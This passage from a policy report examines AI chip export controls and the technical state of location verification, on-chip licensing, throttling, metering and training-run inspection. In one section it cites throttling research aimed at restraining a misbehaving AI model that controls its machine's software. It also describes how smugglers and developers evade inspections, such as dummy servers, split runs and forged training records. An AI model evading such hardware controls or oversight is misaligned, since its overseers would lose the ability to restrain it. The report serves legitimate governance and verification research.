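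The GAIN AI Act is a useful comparison because it needed no new technology. Companies would only have had to change which customers they supplied first and certify that they had done so. Unproven hardware therefore can't explain the Act's defeat. The defeat shows that by December 2025 chip companies could block a China measure even after the Senate had adopted it.

US policy changed twice in 2025. Political demand for oversight of American AI developers collapsed in January. Demand for keeping chips out of China held up through the spring, then weakened between July and December, more in the White House than in Congress. The timing test therefore needs different cut-off dates for oversight proposals and export-control proposals.

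### Why location verification kept its support

On 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales to China, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reported that the plan told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern. This recommendation is hard to explain by either lost political demand or design flaws. The administration had supposedly lost interest in compute governance, yet it recommended one of its central tools while that tool still had the technical gaps that critics complained about.

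Maturity doesn't explain the choice, because Ansari rates cloud customer checks as equally ready and the Action Plan didn't call for them. The plan did call for customer checks at companies that make synthetic DNA, to stop people from ordering the ingredients of a biological weapon, so it didn't reject such checks in general.

The administration's aims better explain why it treated location checks and cloud customer checks differently. It wanted to sell more American chips abroad, and in May it had agreed to large sales in the Gulf. It had also just abandoned the Diffusion Rule's import ceilings, which had limited how many chips could be diverted from any one country. Location checks offered a way to manage that risk without capping sales. They would also apply to exported chips and place no burden on American AI companies, whereas cloud customer checks would have required Amazon, Microsoft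 and Google to check every foreign customer.

Smuggling gave officials another reason to act. Transformer cited a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The government had decided to let China buy some chips, but it could still object to the smuggling of better ones, such as Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

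The endorsement also committed the government to little. The word "explore" set no deadline, and BIS proposed no rule on location checks in the remaining five months of 2025. The Action Plan is therefore good evidence of which purpose still had political support, but weak evidence that this support was strong enough for the White House to impose the checks on Nvidia.

### Europe without the American shift

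The European Union offers a partial check, because it settled its main AI law before Trump returned to office. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. They must then test the model for serious risks, report major incidents and protect it against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act contains no chip registry or hardware mechanism, and it doesn't require cloud companies to verify customers.

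European politicians clearly wanted some oversight of powerful AI, although France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for large models in the final weeks of negotiation. Europe adopted the one compute-based measure that needed no new technology. This fits the design-flaw explanation, which predicts that the cheapest and most mature measures will survive. But the fit may be a coincidence if Europe had separate reasons for leaving out the other measures.

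One possible reason is that Europe lacks leverage, since neither Nvidia nor TSMC is European. ASML is, but the Dutch government licenses exports of its machines, and blocking sales of lithography machines is a clumsy way to get Nvidia to change its firmware. Still, the EU has forced foreign companies to alter hardware before. It made Apple put a USB-C charging port on iPhones sold in Europe, and Apple changed the phone worldwide. The EU could have set similar conditions for AI chips sold in Europe, but Nvidia might have met them with a separate European version, which would have given regulators no information about chips elsewhere.

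The AI Act regulates products on the European market and excludes national security, which remains the responsibility of member states. A registry for catching chips on their way to China would therefore not have fit the Act's purpose, however well the registry worked.

The EU had enough leverage over cloud companies to require them to check their customers' identities, and the checks were technically feasible. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large data centres in Europe and have to obey European law there. The EU already requires online marketplaces to collect and check the identity of their traders, so a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have been familiar. European legislators instead put their duties on AI developers, who have to report a model they train on rented chips even though the company that owns the chips does not have to ask about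 it.

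## Can a chip prove where it is?

An export licence limits where an AI chip may go, but BIS has had no reliable way to check remotely that the chip stayed there. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the location of AI hardware among its unsolved research questions. Location verification kept more political support than the other hardware mechanisms, so it is a good test of whether proposals stalled because of lost political demand or flawed design. If the technology works well enough to catch smugglers, design flaws can't be the main reason that no law required it.

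### How many chips go astray

Diverted chips usually reach China through a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The manufacturer is seldom liable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that under current rules Nvidia is liable for a reseller's conduct only if it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips.

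Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the number from court cases, advertisements and shipping patterns, and their estimates vary widely. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), CNAS estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but different assumptions gave results from tens of thousands to a million. The finished report, which CNAS wrote with IAPS, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). CAIS Action Fund uses a figure of 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

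A criminal case from 2026 suggests that the bottom of the range is too low. US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Wccftech put the value of the chips at $2.5 billion. At the prices above, that would be 50,000 to 70,000 chips in a single alleged scheme, though the scheme may have lasted more than a year and the value may include the rest of each server.

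In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, calling the smuggling "just a fact" and worrying that the cases his agency caught were "just the tip of the iceberg". Even a modest number of smuggled chips would matter to China. Grunewald told *The Economist* that they made up between a tenth and a half of the country's AI training capacity.

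BIS can send inspectors, but it has few of them, and they can be fooled. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors alleged that the men in the Super Micro case showed inspectors dummy servers with the serial numbers of machines already in China. Electronic location checks are meant to prevent this by sending a query that only a working chip could answer.

### Timing a reply

GPS is poorly suited to proving a chip's location because its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead recommended measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

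A chip company or government places servers, called landmarks, in known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip can't have prepared its answer in advance, and the message must have travelled to the chip and back in the measured time.

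Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds a signal covers at most 200*t* kilometres, and it has to cross the distance *d* between landmark and chip twice. So:

d ≤ 200t / 2 = 100t km

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The strict bound is therefore 150*t* kilometres.

Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within about 400 kilometres of the landmark if the signal travels through fibre, or within 600 kilometres by the strict bound, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

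| Round trip to the Singapore landmark | Bound in fibre | Strict bound | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A smuggler who had taken the chip to Shenzhen would need its reply to arrive sooner to make it look closer to the landmark than it is. Congestion, slow equipment and deliberate waiting all delay the reply, which only enlarges the circle on the map where the chip could be. AI Frontiers notes that a reply slow enough to have come from anywhere on Earth would look suspicious.

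A fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, which can rule out that it is in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, so the check can't show that its owner broke the rules.

### Slow networks and honest owners

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a chip that never left its licensed site may still reply slowly. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that slow could have come from anywhere in the world.

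The strict bound, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, makes it harder to clear honest chips. In an IAPS example with real network timings, a slower assumed signal speed placed a chip in Tokyo within 933 kilometres of a landmark in Osaka, close enough to rule out China. Under the strict bound, the same timing gives about 1,400 kilometres, a circle that includes part of the Chinese coast. IAPS's experiments suggested that the strict bound might fail to clear more than half of honest chips. Unless a regulator puts landmarks very close to the chips, it has to choose between a bound that nobody can beat and one that most honest owners can pass.

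Engineers can reduce the error. An undated design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, proposes that landmarks start by timing messages to one another to measure how fast their part of the internet is. Each landmark would then test a chip about 20 times in a row and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a message down. Combining the distances from several landmarks narrows the chip's position further. The document cites research that achieved accuracy of about 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450.

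CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so there is little room for error. At that accuracy, officials could tell Malaysia from mainland China, but they couldn't reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Checks are harder near a restricted border. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a check there would need nearby landmarks and unusually clean measurements.

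For export control, though, officials only need to know whether a chip is still in a permitted country. IAPS treated this as a separate problem, easier than locating a chip anywhere in the world, with simpler calculations and fewer landmarks. It thought a solution was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

### What people have built, and what it costs

The method has worked on a real AI chip. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, described a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, the chip at the centre of many smuggling cases. A small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. Transformer reported that it used security features already present in the H100 and that its landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service.

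The demonstration showed that an H100 could take part in the exchange, but not how often the check would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries, or how it would perform against an owner trying to cheat.

IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and might take as little as six months to put in place, according to Transformer. The yearly server cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million assumes 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. The 2024 report gave a lower estimate, with several dozen landmarks costing under $1 million in total over several years. Forty landmarks at $25,000 each would cost $1 million in the first year alone, so the earlier figure must have assumed cheaper servers. Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is only 0.25% of $5 billion, the low estimate for the value of chips smuggled in 2024.

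Researchers disagree more about how long location checks would take to develop than about how much they would cost. Avellar and Grunewald count delay-based checks among methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated them highly feasible but estimated they would take two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because verifying a treaty between rival governments requires stronger protection against tampering than spotting likely smugglers does.

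Nvidia's record supports the shorter estimates, at least for a basic version. The company had already called such checks technically feasible before it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. This software lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It combines telemetry (routine reports from the server about its own condition) with the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia runs the servers that measure those delays. The chips also use attestation, a signed statement of their identity, so an auditor can tell which chip is reporting.

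Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by 30 November 2026, but didn't say what share of its chips that was. The total is far larger than a laboratory trial, though smaller than the 140,000 chips that CAIS Action Fund says smugglers took to China in 2024 alone. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software is free and that Nvidia now describes it as a way to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". But it began as an optional tool for customers who wanted to look after their equipment. Those customers have little reason to deceive the software, so its success with 100,000 of their chips is weak evidence of how many smuggled chips it would catch.

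### When a chip doesn't answer

The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the chip from responding. The system's value therefore depends on what officials can learn from a missing response, and chips can fail to respond for many innocent reasons.

Delay-based checks can't locate a chip until it is installed, because a chip in a crate can't reply to a landmark server. This leaves a gap between the port and the data centre, and Transformer reported that smuggling typically happens in transit. A deadline for each chip's first check would help, because officials could then ask about any chip that missed it, but they would need a list of the chips that should have checked in.

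Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. Trade associations have argued that this makes compliance with the Chip Security Act impossible for many sites. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill would let such sites use physical audits or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could instead pick a chip at random by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This requires no internet connection, but embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise a substituted chip.

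Chips already sold are another gap. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that an ordinary firmware update could add location checks to chips that Nvidia had already exported. Honest owners could install the update, which would shorten the list of chips BIS couldn't account for, but someone who bought smuggled H100s in Shenzhen would have no reason to. Nvidia's own software, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't yet offer the full check on older chips. The company says it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Voltgrid News reported, although the H100 demonstration suggests that older hardware could support at least a simple version.

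Some exported chips will disappear simply because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an exported fleet of a million chips would lose about 4,500 a year for legitimate reasons. Without a record of repairs and disposals, no one could tell a scrapped chip from one smuggled to Shenzhen.

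Brief network faults would cause many more false alarms, but repeating the check would remove most of them. Suppose a million chips are each checked once a day, and network trouble makes one check in a thousand fail. BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a day. If it looked only at chips that failed three days in a row, and the failures were independent, it would expect about one false alarm every three years. In practice failures aren't independent, because a badly routed connection tends to stay badly routed. The design document still recommends this approach, with officials acting only on a consistent pattern over hours or days.

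Avellar and Grunewald stress that these checks detect violations but don't enforce the law, so someone still has to act when a chip keeps failing them. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would have to notify the government of credible evidence of diversion, and BIS would then have to investigate, often in a country where it has no power to search a building. BIS has little money for this. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't fully close the gap. Slowing or disabling chips that miss their checks would create a much stronger incentive to answer them, but it would also revive foreign buyers' fears of hidden kill switches, and the bill doesn't require it.

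### Keeping the key secret

The landmark identifies a chip by its secret key, so the scheme works only if the key never leaves the chip. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars may justify the effort, especially for a government.

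In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware. Their method identified previously measured chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

IAPS concluded that capable and determined adversaries could probably defeat delay-based checks some of the time, though this would cost money and risk exposure. The bill's sponsors also accept this, writing in a March 2026 document from Senator Tom Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". But a smuggling ring has to hide thousands of chips for years, and one mistake may be enough to start an investigation. Stronger protection would require changes to the hardware, and Ansari judges that tamper-resistant versions still need research.

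### "Potentially infeasible" in public, "of course" in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's on-chip mechanisms were "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that when he discussed technical safeguards privately with Nvidia's representatives, they replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said this in an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, and the account appears in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment or confirmation.

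Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. It is also unclear what Nvidia's representatives understood "this" to mean. Newsroom America reported that the bill would accept facility inspections and company attestations as well as timed signals. Nvidia could arrange inspections, so its representatives might have agreed that the bill was workable without promising a secure electronic check on every chip.

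The public evidence is more persuasive than the private remark. Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the association's statement. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that in 2025 the company was already tracking its own AI chips in its data centres. By March 2026 it was hard to argue that companies couldn't build software to report a chip's approximate location.

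The association's doubts are more reasonable if "feasible" means that location checks must work reliably against smugglers, on every exported chip, by a legal deadline. Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence doesn't show whether the software can meet that standard. When Reuters asked whether it could prevent smuggling, Nvidia confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't elaborate. The two sides may therefore be describing different products. Foster needs only a check that works on most chips and makes smuggling riskier, while the industry's objection is strongest against a tamper-proof system that Congress could rely on completely.

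### Politics or engineering?

For country-level checks on newer chips, the evidence favours the lost-demand explanation, although Congress didn't abandon a measure it had once been ready to pass. No bill to require location checks existed before 2025. Political demand then produced a bill and a line in the AI Action Plan, but it was too weak to turn either into a legal requirement. Nvidia meanwhile released its own basic location check, and in November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Technical problems don't explain why the government didn't even require a trial on a few thousand chips, which would have shown how common false alarms were.

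The design-flaw explanation fits the more ambitious versions better. Nobody had shown that the checks could withstand a government with physical access to the chips or account for the hundreds of thousands of older chips already abroad. These gaps would matter less to an agency deciding which warehouse to visit first than they would in a treaty.

In the threshold model, the damage from a fooled location check depends on how officials use the result. If BIS uses the checks only to choose its inspections, a smuggler who fools them gains little, because BIS would probably have missed that smuggler anyway. But many advocates promise that verification will let the United States sell more chips to countries where smuggling is a risk. If BIS approved those sales because it trusted the checks, a smuggler who fooled them could obtain chips that would otherwise never have left the United States. The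 technology is ready to help choose inspections, but using it to approve sales would require evidence from adversarial trials that neither Nvidia nor the government had published.

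## Can a chip limit or prove what it is used for?

A location check can show that a chip is still in Singapore, but not whether its owner is forecasting the weather or training a model that breaks an international agreement. Controlling use would require chips that stop working without a permit, count their own operations, restrict their links to other chips or keep records for an inspector. Most of these mechanisms, unlike a basic location check, need new hardware or unfinished research, so the design-flaw explanation should be strongest for these proposals.

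### Permits that run out

On-chip licensing works much like prepaid phone credit. A regulator or manufacturer issues a digitally signed licence that lets a chip do a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another licence, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would be of little use once its licence expired. In a version from RAND, a US research organisation, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of normal speed. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already built into Intel's processors.

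The quickest way to add licensing would be through firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips might support it within a year if they had three common security features: they run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block older versions of it, and keep data in protected memory when the power is off. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 had all three. Shavit noted that Nvidia had used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

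A chip's controls are vulnerable because its owner can take the chip apart. With the right equipment, an attacker may be able to make a chip accept unauthorised firmware, although the 2024 proposal argued that this could be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed a sturdier design for future chips, with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across each one. Every block would check licences independently and control circuits that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that defences against physical attack would make the blocks bigger, and reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet manufactured or attacked one.

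### Slowing a chip down

Licensing also needs a way to slow a chip without wrecking it. Ma and Forzani (2026) tested several in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, though their aim was to restrain an AI model that had begun to misbehave, even if it controlled all the software on the machine. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running language models, and restricted the chip's use of its own memory.

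When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt and then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Cutting the chip's main cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of the first stage by 80 percent and the second by only 3 percent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reversed the two figures. Slowing both stages would therefore require both controls.

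Each control would add at most about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store a single bit), a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The slowest control took full effect after about 80,000 clock cycles, or roughly 0.06 milliseconds at the A100's speed. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics ones, mostly slowed down far less than the language models did.

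These results suggest that a chip could selectively slow AI work with little overhead. But Ma and Forzani simulated only running models, not training them, and didn't build a physical chip. They also left to others the harder problems of deciding when to slow the chip and stopping its owner from altering the circuits.

### Counting operations and limiting links

Metering means counting the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but they exist to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari thinks they might suit a regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies but considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

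A legal limit usually applies to a whole training run, which may use thousands of chips, and adding up their counts is hard because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps only a running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 when the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

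*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each chip keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and update an entry only when a higher count arrives. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips exchange.

A developer could also disguise one large run as several small ones by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained data by about three months. If the limit were 10^26 operations per run, a developer would then need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10^27.

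Link limits like the one BIS suggested in 2023 would cap the size of a training cluster without counting anything. Chips could exchange only about 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside their approved group, whereas the H100's fastest links carry 900. Engineers could enforce the limit by encrypting the data chips send so that only approved chips could read it.

Limiting the speed of links between chips has become less useful since 2023. Large training runs used to need very fast links throughout, but researchers have found ways to train with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) on chips in different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It isn't clear whether these methods can keep up with the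 largest models, but a rule that relies on slow links is now much more likely to fail. Ansari rates on-chip link limits as speculative.

### A supervisor in a sealed box

Licences, meters and link limits each enforce a fixed kind of rule, while a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would enforce rules that governments could change later. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the main reports on the idea, including *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

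In the design that Petrie and Aarne describe, a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip checks the chip's work against the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the checks don't depend on trusting the AI chip. The processor can then issue a signed certificate that the work followed the rules, without revealing the model or its training data. Changing the rules would take signatures from an agreed number of parties, so no single government could rewrite them.

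For the rules to bind future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder can bypass them. One option is to discharge a large capacitor into the chip's circuits. The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200, so air or liquid must flow through the walls without leaving a gap that an attacker could use.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. A prototype in April 2025 measured a chip's power use from outside. Power use can hint at the type of work a chip is doing, but the prototype was far from the full design. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described FlexHEGs as "conceptual" and recommended working on licensing and link limits in the meantime.

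### Inspecting a training run

Shavit's 2023 proposal would let a chip run anything and have inspectors find out afterwards what it ran. It relies on a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts at every step. Firmware on each chip would pause the work at random moments and copy the part of the weights held in that chip's memory. The developer would keep this snapshot, and the chip would store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that no other snapshot could practically match. If the timing were predictable, a developer could swap in fake weights just before each copy.

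The developer would also keep a record of each training run, including its settings, its data in the order used, and copies of the model saved during the run, called checkpoints. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of this record, which would keep its contents secret but make any later changes detectable.

Next, inspectors would choose chips at random from a registry, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to the matching snapshot. Inspectors would test the record by choosing pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-running the training between them and seeing whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware variations make each run slightly different.

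| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Log snapshots | Firmware that can pause the chip, read its memory and sign a hash, and that the owner can't replace |
| Keep a training record | No new chip function, but storage for checkpoints that may take up terabytes each |
| Sample chips | A serial number burned into each chip, and packaging that shows signs of tampering |
| Re-run segments | A separate cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks |

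Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable for very large runs. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that. By Shavit's figures, the illegal half would occupy about 4,030 chips for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will hold one from the past month. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 then has a 3.8 percent chance of carrying evidence, so 60 inspections over the year would have about a 90 percent chance of catching the company (1 − 0.962^60).

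Smaller violations are much harder to find. If the limit were set at the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the illegal half would need only about ten H100s for a year, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips.

Shavit also left two basic problems open. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. And nobody had shown how to stop a developer from forging a training record. The re-running method came from earlier work on proving who owns a model, and other researchers had already found ways to defeat it. Forgery would be harder to prevent under a treaty, since a government might spend more on a forgery than on the original training.

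### What researchers have built since

Re-running made real progress in 2026, though in tools built for scientists rather than for treaties. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is meant to let readers of machine-learning papers check how a model was trained. Its system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random selection of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. *SciCheck* (2026) requires researchers to commit to their checkpoints before the segments to re-run are chosen at random, so a cheat can't know in advance which segments will be checked.

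Treaty verification would need much more. Chinchilla, the 2022 model in the title of Shavit's paper, had 70 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. Their working version also assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate the disguised software that signs the records. It would be dangerous to assume this of a government, though it may be fair to assume it of an academic publishing a paper. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the hardware behind attestation, and *OVIG* (2026), another system for checking training, calls such hardware "important but incomplete".

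Rival governments would also have to find a cluster they both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues tried to reduce the need for shared trust in another part of the system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They designed a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, with optical splitters that let each side see what the other receives. Inspectors could later ask for the original data behind any hash and compare it with the work the developer declared. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

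The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work. Tapping each chip would reveal more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judged that those taps would be very difficult to fit.

### How ready are the 20 mechanisms?

For the April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari collected hardware proposals from research published since 2022, merged those that overlapped into 20 mechanisms, and graded each on a four-point scale, a simplified form of the technology readiness levels that engineers use. Six mechanisms appear in two grades because a simple version is more ready than an ambitious one, so the table has 26 entries.

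| Grade | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | 8 |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | 7 |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | 8 |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | 3 |

The eight deployable entries are cloud companies' billing records, software that recognises AI workloads, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspections, cutting off cloud customers, export controls, and rules that make developers report large training runs. None requires a new function on a chip. Some depend on honest users. For example, the workload software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work.

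Ansari grades FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, on-chip meters and proof of training as "requires R&D". Chip companies may have unpublished work that is further along. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower grade, which may be why hardware-enforced licensing ranks so low even though, according to the 2024 firmware proposal, the H100 might support it within a year.

### Slow hardware, moving targets

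Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If Nvidia had started when CNAS published its plan in January 2024, the process would have finished in late 2027 at the earliest. So the lack of such chips at the end of 2025 isn't evidence that the 2025 shift stopped them. By then, political support could have produced at most research funding or a legal requirement for future chips.

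Older chips also limit what inspectors can detect. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that logging requires. A developer could train on these chips unobserved, so Shavit accepted that inspectors could reliably catch only training runs above a certain size.

Controls on chips may not need perfect tamper resistance to be useful. A government laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but Ansari considers it implausible that anyone could do this to thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run. For treaties, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

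Spreading training over several sites undermines link limits. It can also keep a developer below each cloud company's reporting threshold, since the developer can make a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations look like 58 separate runs of 10^22. Snapshots would still work because each chip takes its own, but inspectors would need to know about every chip and sample across all the companies that might be cooperating.

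Other changes weaken any rule based on the size of a training run. Further training of a finished model, known as fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time for each question, or use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. As algorithms improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would require inspectors to examine more chips. A verified training record would help because inspectors could use it to test what the model can do instead of relying on the number of operations used to train it.

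### Would more money have solved these problems?

Supporters of these mechanisms can reply that technology stays immature when nobody pays to develop it. Chip companies have little reason to build a function that no customer or law requires, and officials hesitate to require a function that doesn't exist. In the threshold model, research lowers a proposal's cost and risk of failure, but a government will fund the research only if it already values the result. Weak demand can therefore leave a proposal with design flaws a few years later.

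Spending records give this reply some support. Ammann and Dalrymple believed that a dedicated, publicly backed research programme like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, was missing, and they called for one in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, also known as Davidad, cites as a precedent a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017 and showed that engineers could write software with no exploitable bugs.

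Some funding for governance hardware existed, but *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, prioritized firmware and add-ons for existing chips over anything that needed a new chip design. This made the most ambitious mechanisms the least likely to receive the funding.

The US government spends heavily on chip research that it wants. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced plans to give seven companies $874 million for work on photonics, packaging, memory and other technologies, and its summary mentioned no governance functions. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project for a prototype graphics processor that resists outside interference and data theft. The project shows that officials will pay for a protected chip when they have a use for it. But a governance chip has to resist interference by its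 owner, while the military's processor protects its owner's work from outsiders.

Even cheap steps had not yet been taken. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration of their network device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Any government that seriously wanted to verify a treaty could afford that. Work on re-running, by contrast, advanced as soon as scientists wanted it for their own papers.

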